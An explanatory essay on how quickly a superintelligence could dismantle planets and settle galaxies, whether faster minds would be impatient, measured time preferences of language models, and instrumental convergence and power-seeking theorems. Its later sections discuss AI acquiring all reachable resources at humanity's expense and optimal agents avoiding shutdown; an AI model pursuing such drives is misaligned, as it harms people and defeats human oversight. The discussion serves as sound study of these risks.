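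### Dismantling Mercury

The best-known calculation of how fast this rebuilding could go is *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It examines whether a civilisation could build a Dyson swarm and use its power to launch probes to other galaxies, with only technology that known physics allows and that people might plausibly develop. Its account of taking planets apart is based on unpublished work by Bradbury.

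Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines dig up rock, launch it with electromagnetic guns and turn it into collectors in orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam power back to Mercury for more digging. They assume that a third of the sunlight striking the collectors reaches Mercury as usable power, and that a tenth of that power goes into launching material. They also assume that half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors, and that each batch takes five years to process and move into position. On these assumptions the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

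The five-year wait accounts for most of the 31 years. If machines could process and place the collectors in six months, the whole job would probably take only a few years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider most of the other details unimportant because the growth is exponential. Halving the collectors' efficiency, for example, doesn't double the total time.

Sandberg later tried a simpler model on his blog page *What kinds of grand futures are there?*. Each square metre of collector gathers about 300 watts, and lifting and processing the kilogram of material for another square metre takes about 40 megajoules. A collector therefore gathers enough energy to make a second one in about 37 hours, and a few hundred square metres grow to surround the Sun in 78 days. This assumes that the material comes from the Earth, whose gravity makes it harder to use than an asteroid. Nearly all of the visible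 change comes at the end, and halfway through the project would still look like a small mining operation.

Sandberg expected the work to take longer than 78 days, because moving material as far as the Earth is from the Sun takes about a year and machines need time to turn raw rock into parts. He also looked at reproduction times for living things and machines, which rise roughly with the fourth root of their mass. By this rule, replicators weighing a hundred tonnes would double in number about every 5.6 years and take around 400 years to convert a planet. The conversion would take thousands of years only if the replicators were even heavier or something else delayed them.

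All of these figures depend on exponential growth. Sandberg calculated that a million present-day solar-panel factories, running at a constant rate, would need 140 billion years to make enough panels to surround the Sun. The project is feasible only if machines can build the factories as well as the panels.

### Getting rid of the heat

Leitl and Bradbury had already disagreed in July 1999 about dismantling Mercury. Bradbury thought it could be done in 11 days, but Leitl doubted this because of waste heat. Every machine turns some of its energy into heat, and in space that heat can leave only as radiation or in the material being thrown off.

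To take Mercury apart in 11 days, machines would have to apply about 25 billion watts to each square metre of its surface. Even if only 1 percent of that became heat, the surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away, so Leitl's objection was serious.

In *Planetary Dismantlement*, Bradbury (1999) proposed using the heat to melt the planet, which would make the material easier to move and separate. Machines could then launch molten rock in heat-resistant containers and let it cool in space, or vaporise the rock and collect it on a series of cooler screens further out. They could also build radiators on towers that kept growing as the work sped up. Bradbury calculated that diamond-like radiators would need to form a sphere about 20 million kilometres in radius, less than half the radius of Mercury's orbit. He admitted that moving everything from there into orbit around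 the Sun would be a nightmare.

The same problem affects slower schedules. Suppose the machines must stay below 1,000 kelvin, or about 730°C, and produce one joule of waste heat for every joule they use to lift material. Mercury's surface can radiate about 4 × 10¹⁸ watts at that temperature, so the job would take more than 13,000 years. To finish in thirty years, the machines would need radiators with about 450 times the area of the planet, which is still less than a millionth of the area of the finished swarm.

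Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is less efficient than this, since nine-tenths of the power delivered to Mercury goes to processing or is lost. If half of all the delivered energy became heat at the surface during the last four years, the surface would be about twice as hot as the Sun's. They mention that the core would be hard to cool and that some of its heat might help power the project, but they leave cooling out of the timetable. To finish in 31 years, the project would need either a large radiator system or some way for the departing material to carry away most of the heat.

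Asteroids avoid much of this trouble because they have more surface for their mass than a planet and almost no gravity, and thousands can be mined at once. Leitl preferred them in 1999 and again in 2002. They get weaker sunlight than Mercury and have much less total mass, but a swarm made of thin enough film needs very little material. Heat is therefore a better argument against dismantling planets in days than against dimming the Sun within a few decades.

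### Factories that build factories

All of these schedules begin with a machine that can reproduce itself, but nobody has built one that can do so from raw rock. Billy Brown did not think the Singularity depended on nanotechnology, which he called a convenient tool in *No Singularity?* (Brown, 1999). Without it, he wrote, everything would "just take a little longer". We can now estimate how much longer from recent work on how quickly ordinary factories and robots could double if AI did the thinking.

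Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical growth to start later than software growth and be slower at first. They describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Finally, very small machines build things with atomic precision.

The paper estimates the first robot doubling time in two ways. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that value were reinvested in them, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one year or less. The second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost and time of building new factories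 raises this estimate to about a year. The paper elsewhere widens the estimate to "a few years", and it describes itself as a rough research note.

Growth then speeds up because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the history of other industries that the robot population would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the series adds up to six years. Recursive Moore's law uses the same arithmetic and has the same weakness, since something must eventually stop the doubling time from shrinking. But a minimum doubling time of one week would add only about two months before the robots reached the limit set by the Earth's sunlight, which Davidson and Hadshar put at 10¹⁴ robots. Nearly all of the six years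 goes on the first few doublings, so the total time depends far more on the starting speed than on the final one.

For the final speed, they suggest that the fastest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence. Fruit flies show that matter can copy itself quickly, but they don't build chip factories. Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and much less about how difficult a Dyson swarm would be to build. It recommends choosing a particular technology, stating what the AI can do, and working out how long the job would take.

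Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates how fast American industry could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work and technology did not otherwise improve. It uses government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, such as how much steel goes into machinery and how much machinery goes into making steel. After allowing for the cost of robots, poorer mines and construction delays, it estimates a doubling time of between nine months and 1.2 years. If people consume part of the output, the doubling time rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years.

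This supports Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate with much better data, and it also answers Brown. With present methods of production and no consumption, 58 doublings would take 44 to 70 years if the same rates held in space. That is considerably longer than Leitl or Corbin had in mind, but much shorter than a thousand years.

Binder's fourth instalment estimates how far better technology could shorten the doubling time. A power system can't grow faster than it generates the energy used to build it, and today's solar panels take about a year to do this. Most of a panel's mass is there to make it last for decades, but an economy that doubles every few weeks would be better off with flimsy panels that last a year. Binder designs such a system, including power lines and batteries, that would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Once he counts the factories and the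 delays between them, the system could double in ten days to a month.

That figure covers energy only. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about robots and computer chips, which need long supply chains. His design also uses iodine and caesium, and known reserves of these would last only until world power use reached about five times its present level. Builders would then have to get iodine from seawater and use a design without caesium.

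Today's robot industry is far from these limits. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most of the robots were for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry, was doubling about every eight years. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The world's supply of precision gears would currently limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030.

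They assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so their figures cover the years before full automation, which Binder's model assumes has already happened. A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder online commented, fairly, that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Yearly doubling looks physically realistic once robots can do all the work, while monthly doubling depends on machines that nobody has designed yet.

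Growth on Earth would soon reach its limits. The world uses about 18 trillion watts, and 13 doublings would bring this up to all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Going much further with fusion or fission would make the Earth too hot to live on. Another 31 doublings would reach the full output of the Sun, but that growth would have to happen in space. At one doubling a year, energy use would match the sunlight reaching Earth in 13 years and the Sun's full output 31 years later.

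### Beyond the solar system

After that, exponential growth has to stop. Machines can double their power again only by reaching another star, and nothing travels faster than light. The matter they can reach lies inside a sphere whose radius grows no faster than the speed of light. The volume of a sphere rises with the cube of its radius, so in ten times as long, machines can reach at most a thousand times as much matter.

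Each doubling of the volume takes 26 percent of the time elapsed so far. A century after leaving the Sun, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after a thousand years it takes 260. Because the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc, the number of stars in reach grows roughly with the square of the time after the first thousand years or so. Factories that copy themselves in a day would spread hardly any faster than factories that take ten years, since nearly all of the time in both cases would be spent waiting for ships to arrive.

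The far edge of the Milky Way is about 75,000 light years from the Sun. Reaching it would take at least 75,000 years, or 750,000 at a tenth of the speed of light. Spudboy100 (2000), in *Singularity in the newspapers*, told the Extropians list that the spread through the galaxy might take "millennia", with bottlenecks and plateaus. Several thousand years would be too short even without the bottlenecks.

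Armstrong and Sandberg showed that a Dyson swarm has enough power to send probes to every reachable galaxy at about the same time, so settlers needn't hop from one star to the next. Each probe carries a replicator that finds an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself and sets up a new swarm. Two or three generations would be enough to reach almost every star in range. The table gives their results for three kinds of rocket, which the probes need only to slow down on arrival.

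| Rocket | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Sunlight needed to launch 30-gram replicators | Sunlight needed to launch 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 percent | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80 percent | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99 percent | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The "six hours" in the title of Armstrong and Sandberg's "Eternity in Six Hours" is the time a finished Dyson swarm would need to gather the energy for the fusion launches. This figure assumes a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this weight partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, which would have taken 500 years to copy itself. Using the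 heavier replicator would increase the time from a few hours to thousands of years, which is still short compared with the journey.

They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the force of a grenade. Their plan therefore sends 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed, hoping that one arrives. If space contained ten times as many large grains as they assume, it would be hard to reach galaxies beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours.

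Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take five million years to reach it. The most distant targets would take many billions of years, because the expansion of the universe carries them further away while the probes travel. Sandberg estimates that probes would have to set out within about 100 billion years to reach remote galaxies at all.

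## Whether a faster mind would be less willing to wait

A probe's five-million-year flight to Andromeda would feel like five trillion years to a mind that thought a million times as fast as a human. In 1996 Dan Clemmensen argued that a superintelligence might never launch such a probe, because any return would come too late to be worth having. In 1999 Billy Brown argued that even rebuilding the Earth would take longer than it would be willing to wait. Both assumed that a faster mind would be more impatient, which seems natural but needs a good deal of support.

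### The same wait on two clocks

The table converts some of the waits discussed so far into subjective time, at a million times human speed and at Brown's figure of a trillion times.

| Wait | Outside clock | At a million times human speed | At a trillion times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown's "several days" of moving atoms | 3 days | 8,200 years | 8.2 billion years |
| Round trip to the nearest star at almost the speed of light | 8.5 years | 8.5 million years | 8.5 trillion years |
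| Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart | 31 years | 31 million years | 31 trillion years |

Three days at Brown's speed converts to more than half the age of the universe. So someone who says a project took days and someone who says it took billions of years may be describing the same wait. The conversion shows how much thinking a mind could do in that time, but not whether the mind would object to waiting.

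### Discount rates

Whether a faster mind would be less willing to wait depends partly on its discount rate, which is how quickly the value it places on a benefit falls as the delay grows. *LLM economicus* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) traces the standard model of discounting to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937. In this model, value shrinks by the same proportion in every period. If a benefit loses 1 percent of its value for each year of delay, it is worth 0.99^t of its full value when it is t years away, and about half at 69 years.

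Suppose a mind discounts by 1 percent per subjective year and thinks a million times as fast as a human. A benefit loses half its value for every 69 subjective years of delay, which is 36 minutes by an outside clock. A benefit one day away is therefore worth about a trillionth of its full value. If the mind valued matter by weight, it would prefer one gram now to all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, roughly 10⁵⁶ grams, in five days.

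Such a mind would build very little, because an investment has to grow faster than the discount rate to be worth making. The mind's factories would have to double in less than 36 minutes. Some bacteria double that fast, but the fastest solar-power system in Damon Binder's calculations takes at least ten days.

If the mind discounts by 1 percent per objective year instead, a benefit 69 years away loses half its value, however fast the mind thinks. If its discount rate is zero, delay alone doesn't reduce a benefit's value, so a benefit in a billion years counts as much as the same benefit today. Thinking faster makes a mind less willing to wait only if its discount rate is above zero and applies to subjective time.

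A mind with a zero rate of pure impatience could still have reasons to hurry. Resources committed to one project can't be used for anything else until the project produces a benefit, which economists call an opportunity cost. The mind might also lose the benefit, or be destroyed, before the benefit arrives. People often combine these reasons with pure impatience in a single discount rate, but thinking faster doesn't necessarily increase all of them.

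### Clemmensen's argument

Clemmensen wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, the problem Hanson's *The Great Filter* examines. A superintelligence that launches a probe gives up matter it could use for computing at home, and can eventually get back only matter or information. Clemmensen assumed that a computer made from the probe's mass would work out any useful information long before a message could arrive from another star. The superintelligence would therefore use everything in its own system and send nothing out.

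Clemmensen also expected it to speed itself up by several orders of magnitude by compressing its mass into a neutron star, which would make the wait even longer in subjective time. He later called the neutron-star computer idle speculation and said he had taken it from Robert Forward's novel *Dragon's Egg*.

Hanson replied that Clemmensen seemed to believe in "some natural discount rate, determined by the computer hardware", and that he didn't see why there should be one. This is the most important objection in the exchange, and the behavior of ordinary computers supports it. A chess program that gives up a pawn for an attack ten moves later will choose the same sacrifice on a faster machine, but in less time. Given the same amount of time, it can search further ahead on the faster machine.

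Clemmensen answered that he was not an economist and had not thought of the problem in terms of discount rates. He restated it as a comparison between what the probe's mass could compute at home and what the probe could bring back. The first was enormous because the superintelligence was so fast, and he saw nothing the probe could bring back that would match it.

Hanson objected that some information can't be computed without the right inputs, however long a mind stays home and thinks. He also objected that, even with the inputs, there may be no limit to how much computing a short question can take, so a mind with such questions could use new computers however late they came. He said a proof that every computer has some minimum discount rate would be well worth publishing, but that Clemmensen was far from having one. The next day Hanson summed up Clemmensen's position as the view that any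 agent would rather stay home and compute, and called this "a remarkable claim".

### What a probe costs a fast mind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom then distinguished two things Clemmensen might mean. The first was that a superintelligence might be biased towards the near future, as humans are. Bostrom allowed that all superintelligences might be "irrational" in this way, but gave no reason to expect it. The second was that a superintelligence might be trying to carry out as much valuable computation as possible over its whole life, and avoid investments that take resources away from this. He thought such a mind would normally choose to expand.

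A simple version of Bostrom's argument assumes that computing power is proportional to mass. Suppose a superintelligence that will last T years puts a fraction e of its mass into a mission that gives it a second star system of the same size after t years. It gives up e × T years of its present output and gains T − t years, so the mission is worthwhile if e is less than 1 − t/T. Bostrom imagined gains that arrive after perhaps a thousand years and last for perhaps billions. If T is one billion years and t is a thousand, the mission is worthwhile unless it uses more than 99.9999 percent of the superintelligence's mass.

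Hardware speed doesn't affect this result. A mind that computes a trillion times faster loses a trillion times more computation when it gives up the probe's mass, but it also gains a trillion times more at the new star. That gain is the large quantity Clemmensen couldn't find for the other side of his comparison.

The sacrifice could be small. Armstrong and Sandberg's later figures put the energy needed for fusion launches of 30-gram replicators at about 30 microseconds of the Sun's output for each galaxy. A mind that ran on all of the Sun's power at Brown's speed would give up roughly one subjective year of thought for each galaxy.

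The calculation changes if extra mass hardly helps. For Clemmensen to be right, Bostrom wrote, a slight loss of resources would have to greatly reduce a superintelligence's useful computing while a slight gain added almost nothing, and this would have to be true at every level of resources. A single threshold, beyond which more mass was useless, would not be enough. A superintelligence below the threshold would want more, and since new resources come in lumps as large as a planet or a solar system, most would end up well above it, with plenty to spare for further missions. If a mind can split valuable work among many computers, the returns to extra mass can't fall nearly fast enough for Clemmensen to be right.

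Some work may be impossible to split in this way. At a trillion times human speed, a signal moving at the speed of light takes nearly an hour of subjective time to cross one metre. A mind that wanted to remain single and closely connected would have to be tiny or extremely dense, which is why a neutron star might appeal to it. Matter light years away would be no use as part of its brain. This is a better argument for staying home than impatience, but it only works if the mind places no value on separate minds or on anything else that could exist elsewhere.

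Clemmensen later told Bostrom that he didn't really believe superintelligences would behave as he had described, because he thought their motives would be incomprehensible to humans. He had meant the "computational discount rate" only as an example of a reason that might apply to all of them. Looking for such a reason is sensible, but impatience is a poor candidate unless something makes every superintelligence impatient.

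### Selection for patience

Hanson thought that competition would have the opposite effect. When Clemmensen first suggested that a superintelligence would stay in its own system, Hanson replied that evolution shapes discount rates. In a population with varied discount rates, the agents whose rates best match the growth available to them will come to dominate. While machines can double every year, even an impatient agent will invest. Once the solar system is full and growth there stops, only agents that value more distant returns will still find something worth investing in. They will gain resources at the expense of the others until missions to other stars look attractive. Hanson also expected varied motives to make some expansion likely.

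The limits on expansion strengthen this argument. A sphere whose radius grows at a steady speed gains about 3 percent in volume a year after a century, and 0.3 percent a year after a thousand years. An agent that required a return of 1 percent a year would stop expanding after about three centuries, and more patient agents would take whatever lay beyond. In his reply to Bostrom, Hanson applied the same reasoning to people. He argued that the human discount rate was not biased, because it suited the conditions in which it evolved.

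Clemmensen objected that this requires more than one superintelligence in a star system, whereas he assumed exactly one. He imagined that its discount rate would jump once it was using all local resources. It would then study its next move exhaustively and might conclude that nothing outside was worth the effort. Hanson answered that even a single person's preferences can be a weighted average of those of many parts. He argued that Clemmensen needed some process that would make all of those parts give almost no weight to distant returns, and that evolution seemed to select for the opposite.

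Clemmensen has a point about selection. It needs variation and competition, and a mind that copied its goals exactly and tolerated no rivals would provide neither. But such a mind would keep whatever discount rate it began with, and Clemmensen never showed that this rate would be high. Hanson still considered the question important years later. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he listed the day when the dominant actors take a long view among the key future dates, arguably as important as extinction or the end of exponential growth.

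### Brown's migrating mind

Clemmensen describes a mind that is too impatient to visit another star but willing to rebuild its own solar system, which is hard to reconcile. Taking Jupiter apart would use 170 years of the Sun's entire output, while a message could travel to the nearest star and back in about nine years. The benefits of rebuilding would arrive gradually, but a mind that ignored the stars because of the subjective delay would probably leave most of Jupiter intact too.

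Brown's version is more consistent, because his superintelligence would find even a few days of moving atoms unbearable and would leave before it had changed much of the Earth. He thought it would move into a custom-engineered reality, if physics allows one, or else to somewhere like a neutron star. He concluded that the odds were in humanity's favour.

In *Migrating SI*, Clemmensen (1999) pointed out that migration takes time too. The nearest known neutron star is about 400 light years away, so for a mind running at Brown's speed, even a trip at the speed of light would last 400 trillion subjective years. A mind that refused to wait eight billion years for a building project would be unlikely to choose a wait almost fifty thousand times as long. Clemmensen expected it to turn the Sun into a neutron star instead. If it had to travel, it would take as much of the solar system with it as it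 could, for fuel and for computing on the way, and humanity would be no safer in either case.

Brown replied that the Sun is too light to form a neutron star. It will never collapse into one by itself, but theoretical models suggest that much less matter could remain a neutron star if something compressed it first. He also expected a superintelligence to discover new physics and find a better option than any he had listed. This may be true, but new physics could just as easily give the superintelligence a new use for the Earth.

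Brown also replied that the superintelligence might not experience the trip at all, because it could switch to "a waiting state for the duration". This weakens his own case, because a mind that can switch itself off for 400 years of travel can also do so for three days while machines gather atoms, and it would experience no wait in either case.

Even a mind that pauses loses the thinking it could have done with the power available, although it can do that thinking later if it runs on stored fuel. Stars also keep burning while it waits. But this waste depends on how much time passes in the outside world, so it gives a fast mind no more reason than a slow one to abandon a project.

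### Danger and speed

The risk of loss gives a fast mind a better reason to hurry, at least if the danger comes from its own thinking. Outside threats, such as asteroids or hostile neighbours, are equally likely in any objective year however fast the mind thinks. If a superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, it has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century, whether it thinks at human speed or a trillion times faster.

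Suppose, however, that each subjective year brings a one-in-a-million chance that the mind corrupts its goals or breaks down beyond repair. It would last about a million years on average at human speed, but only about one calendar year at a million times that speed. The faster mind would have a strong reason to finish anything important within months, even if it was perfectly patient and nothing outside could harm it.

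A faster mind could also reduce the danger by checking itself against stored copies, thinking more slowly, or pausing when it had nothing urgent to do. Copies of the mind around another star might survive whatever destroyed the original, so the danger isn't clearly a reason to stay home. But a mind that expected its goals to drift might hesitate to send out copies, because their goals could drift too.

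### Time preference in language models

Nobody can test the patience of a superintelligence, but researchers have tested language models with questions like those psychologists ask people, such as whether they would prefer $100 now or more money later. In 2024, Ross and colleagues found that every model they tested discounted the future more steeply than humans do. Later studies of other models have found quite different results.

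The most careful measurements are in *EconEvals* (2025), by Fish, Shephard and colleagues. They asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum one month to five years later. They repeated each question 20 times, reversed the order of the options in half the trials, and worked out which annual interest rate best matched each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models were fairly consistent, and adding different names for the user made little difference.

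These rates may have little to do with impatience. A person who takes $100 now can earn interest on it, so a sensible adviser would ask for more than $100 later, even for someone who didn't mind waiting. The models were also choosing for a user, not for themselves. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates apply in other settings.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, on which a benefit x after a delay d is worth x/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply value falls. Larger models fitted this type of curve better than smaller ones, although the main analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve. People also tend to discount hyperbolically. Their impatience is strongest over short delays and weakens over long ones, so they may plan to wait for a larger reward and then change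 their minds when the smaller one is close.

The shape of the discount curve matters a great deal for a fast mind. Suppose a mind runs a million times faster than a human, k is 1 percent per subjective year, and a benefit arrives after the 8.5-year round trip to the nearest star. With hyperbolic discounting, the benefit keeps about 1/85,000 of its value, which would still easily justify a 30-gram probe. With a constant rate of 1 percent, the fraction it keeps has more than 37,000 zeros after the decimal point. Clemmensen's conclusion therefore requires subjective discounting at a constant rate, which doesn't fit people or GPT-4o.

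Other results suggest that many models have no settled time preference to extrapolate from. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that for most of the models it tested, willingness to wait did not change in an orderly way with the delay and the size of the reward. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when a prompt told them to be future-oriented. A preference that changes with an instruction is weak evidence of what a model would choose without one.

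In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured discounting three to eight times less steep than in humans, the reverse of the 2024 result. They also gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 960 investment questions that offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the question set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Several of the most advanced models got nearly all of these questions right.

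The same researchers more than tripled the odds that Qwen would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one by adding a signal to its internal activity. They did this without changing how fast the model ran, which fits Hanson's view that patience isn't a property of the hardware.

Even a stable set of answers might not predict what a model does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' answers on standard preference tests with their behaviour in three games about shared resources. The answers did not consistently predict the behaviour, although behaviour in one game helped to predict behaviour in another. The tests mostly concerned fairness and the environment, but the same mismatch could easily exist for patience. Choosing between $100 today and $105 next month is also very different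 from deciding whether to wait a thousand years for a star.

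## Why almost any goal seems to call for using everything promptly

Even a perfectly patient superintelligence might have reason to take everything within reach. In an April 1998 argument about energy on the Extropians list, Paul Hughes wrote that the Sun could power the world economy at its current rate of consumption for several trillion years, and Sullivan replied that it would burn out in five billion. Clemmensen thought they were talking about different periods. He thought energy was plentiful before the Singularity, but that afterwards a superintelligence could think of projects that needed far more. His example was turning the solar system's mass into neutronium for its computer, which would probably harm "anybody else that is still around".

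The design shows how much matter a superintelligence could use in pursuit of computing power. Most of the solar system's mass would go into the core of the star, where it would be hard to use for computing. All the computing would happen in the crust, at about a thousand times the density of nanotechnology made from ordinary matter. Clemmensen added that if this turned out to be impossible, the superintelligence might still want all the matter for another kind of computer.

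Clemmensen's example assumes a mind that wants computing power. The question Bostrom put to Brown in March 1999 applies to a mind that wants almost anything. If the atoms around it would leave it better off, "however slightly", why wouldn't it take them? The argument behind the question has four premises:

1. More matter and energy help with nearly any goal.
2. The agent never fully achieves its goal, so it always has some use for more.
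3. Delay loses something that the agent cannot get back.
4. Taking the resources harms nothing else that the agent values.

If all of these are true, the agent should take everything it can reach and start immediately. If delay loses nothing, it can take everything later. The word "slightly" makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a slight gain is only worth having if it outweighs what the agent gives up to get it, including any harm to other things it cares about. Brown began his reply with this point. He expected a superintelligence to work out its own ethics and thought it more likely than humans to get them right, but he left open whether its morals would agree with ours.

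### From a chess robot to the reachable universe

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro extended the argument to AI systems in general. He expected systems that improve themselves to eventually behave roughly like rational economic agents, and therefore to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called such tendencies "drives" and thought they would appear in almost any advanced system unless its designers counteracted them.

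Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on his website, adds that it could use money for chess books and tutors. It would therefore develop subgoals to get more of both. It would also have reason to spread copies of itself around, so that losing one would matter less. The talk posted as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) was given at a conference that had heard about the ethics of military robots, and in it Omohundro said that chess robots could be harmful too.

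Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued as a means to something else, would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Together they suggest that people could predict something about a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing anything about its final goals.

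Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have reason to gather more matter even if it had no neighbours. He was answering the objection that people pile up wealth mostly for social reasons, such as status, so a superintelligence on its own might be content with enough computers to run its mind and a pleasant virtual world. He replied that advanced technology makes raw matter useful for almost any purpose. A mind could use extra matter to run for longer, keep backups or build defences. Matter would also take very little effort to acquire, since one successful self-copying probe could start settling much of the observable universe.

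Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have a use for distant stars. It could turn them into computers that worked out the best arrangement of the planet, and into defences around it. Each addition might help much less than the last, but the effort needed to add more would keep falling too. Discounting the future at a steady rate need not end the process, because it reduces the weight given to a later launch's effort and to its gain by the same proportion, apart from the extra discounting of the gain for travel time.

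This is a good answer to anyone who expects modest goals to need only modest resources, but it depends on counting all the drawbacks of acquiring more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that adding options can't lower the best result an agent can expect, provided that the old options stay available and keep their value. But acquiring something takes time, may change the agent's surroundings and may provoke a response. Bostrom himself made exceptions for agents without cheap space technology and for those with powerful rivals.

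### The cost of a second's delay

The best-known estimate of the losses from delay concerns a civilisation rather than a single mind. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many worthwhile lives humanity loses by not yet having settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He put the number of stars at 10¹³ and, drawing on Bradbury's work on Matrioshka brains, estimated that computers around each star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

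Some readers may not think simulated people count, so Bostrom repeated the calculation for biological humans. With ten billion people around an average star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make haste overwhelmingly important. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. If the resources would last a billion years at a steady rate of use, one percent of their value is equivalent to ten million years of use. It would therefore be worth waiting ten million years to reduce the risk of losing everything by one percentage point. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". On the same assumptions, a delay of a century is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one part in ten million.

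A superintelligence with a very ambitious goal would face the same trade-off. If it could make a fatal mistake less likely by checking its plans for another thousand years, it should usually check them. It would have reason to hurry only once waiting longer stopped improving its chances of success.

Bostrom's conclusion changes for someone who cares about people who are alive now or will exist anyway, and not about creating as many lives as possible. Those people may die of old age before the benefits arrive, so speed has to be balanced against safety. A superintelligence whose goal involved something perishable would face a similar trade-off. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now mostly use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failed expansion, although he introduced it for the loss from delay.

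### What the theorems prove

Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Critics have replied that stories like this project human motives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically.

Their model world has a finite number of states, and an agent that moves between them. A reward function gives each state a value and represents the agent's goal. The agent follows an optimal policy, which means that it always makes the moves that bring the largest total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

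POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can get from s, and R(s) is the reward it gets for starting there. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. Suppose every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is ½. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of ⅔.

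The central proof works by swapping rewards. In a simple case, an agent can go left to one place where it can stay, or right to a choice of two. Whenever left is best, swapping its reward with that of a place on the right makes right best. Three different rewards can be arranged in six ways, and going right is best in four of them. Turner and colleagues generalise this to show that, in worlds with suitable symmetries, at least as many arrangements favour keeping more options open as favour the reverse. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, because survival can lead to thousands of endings and death leads to only one.

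*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the result. In one small example, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the arrangements, while the earlier proof guaranteed only half. For Pac-Man, the paper suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

These theorems are about options, so they apply to matter only if it provides options. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents that hardly discount the future gather resources at the expense of others. The proofs assume perfectly optimal behaviour and give every arrangement of rewards equal weight, although designers choose rewards for a purpose. In some worlds, gaining power delays achieving most goals.

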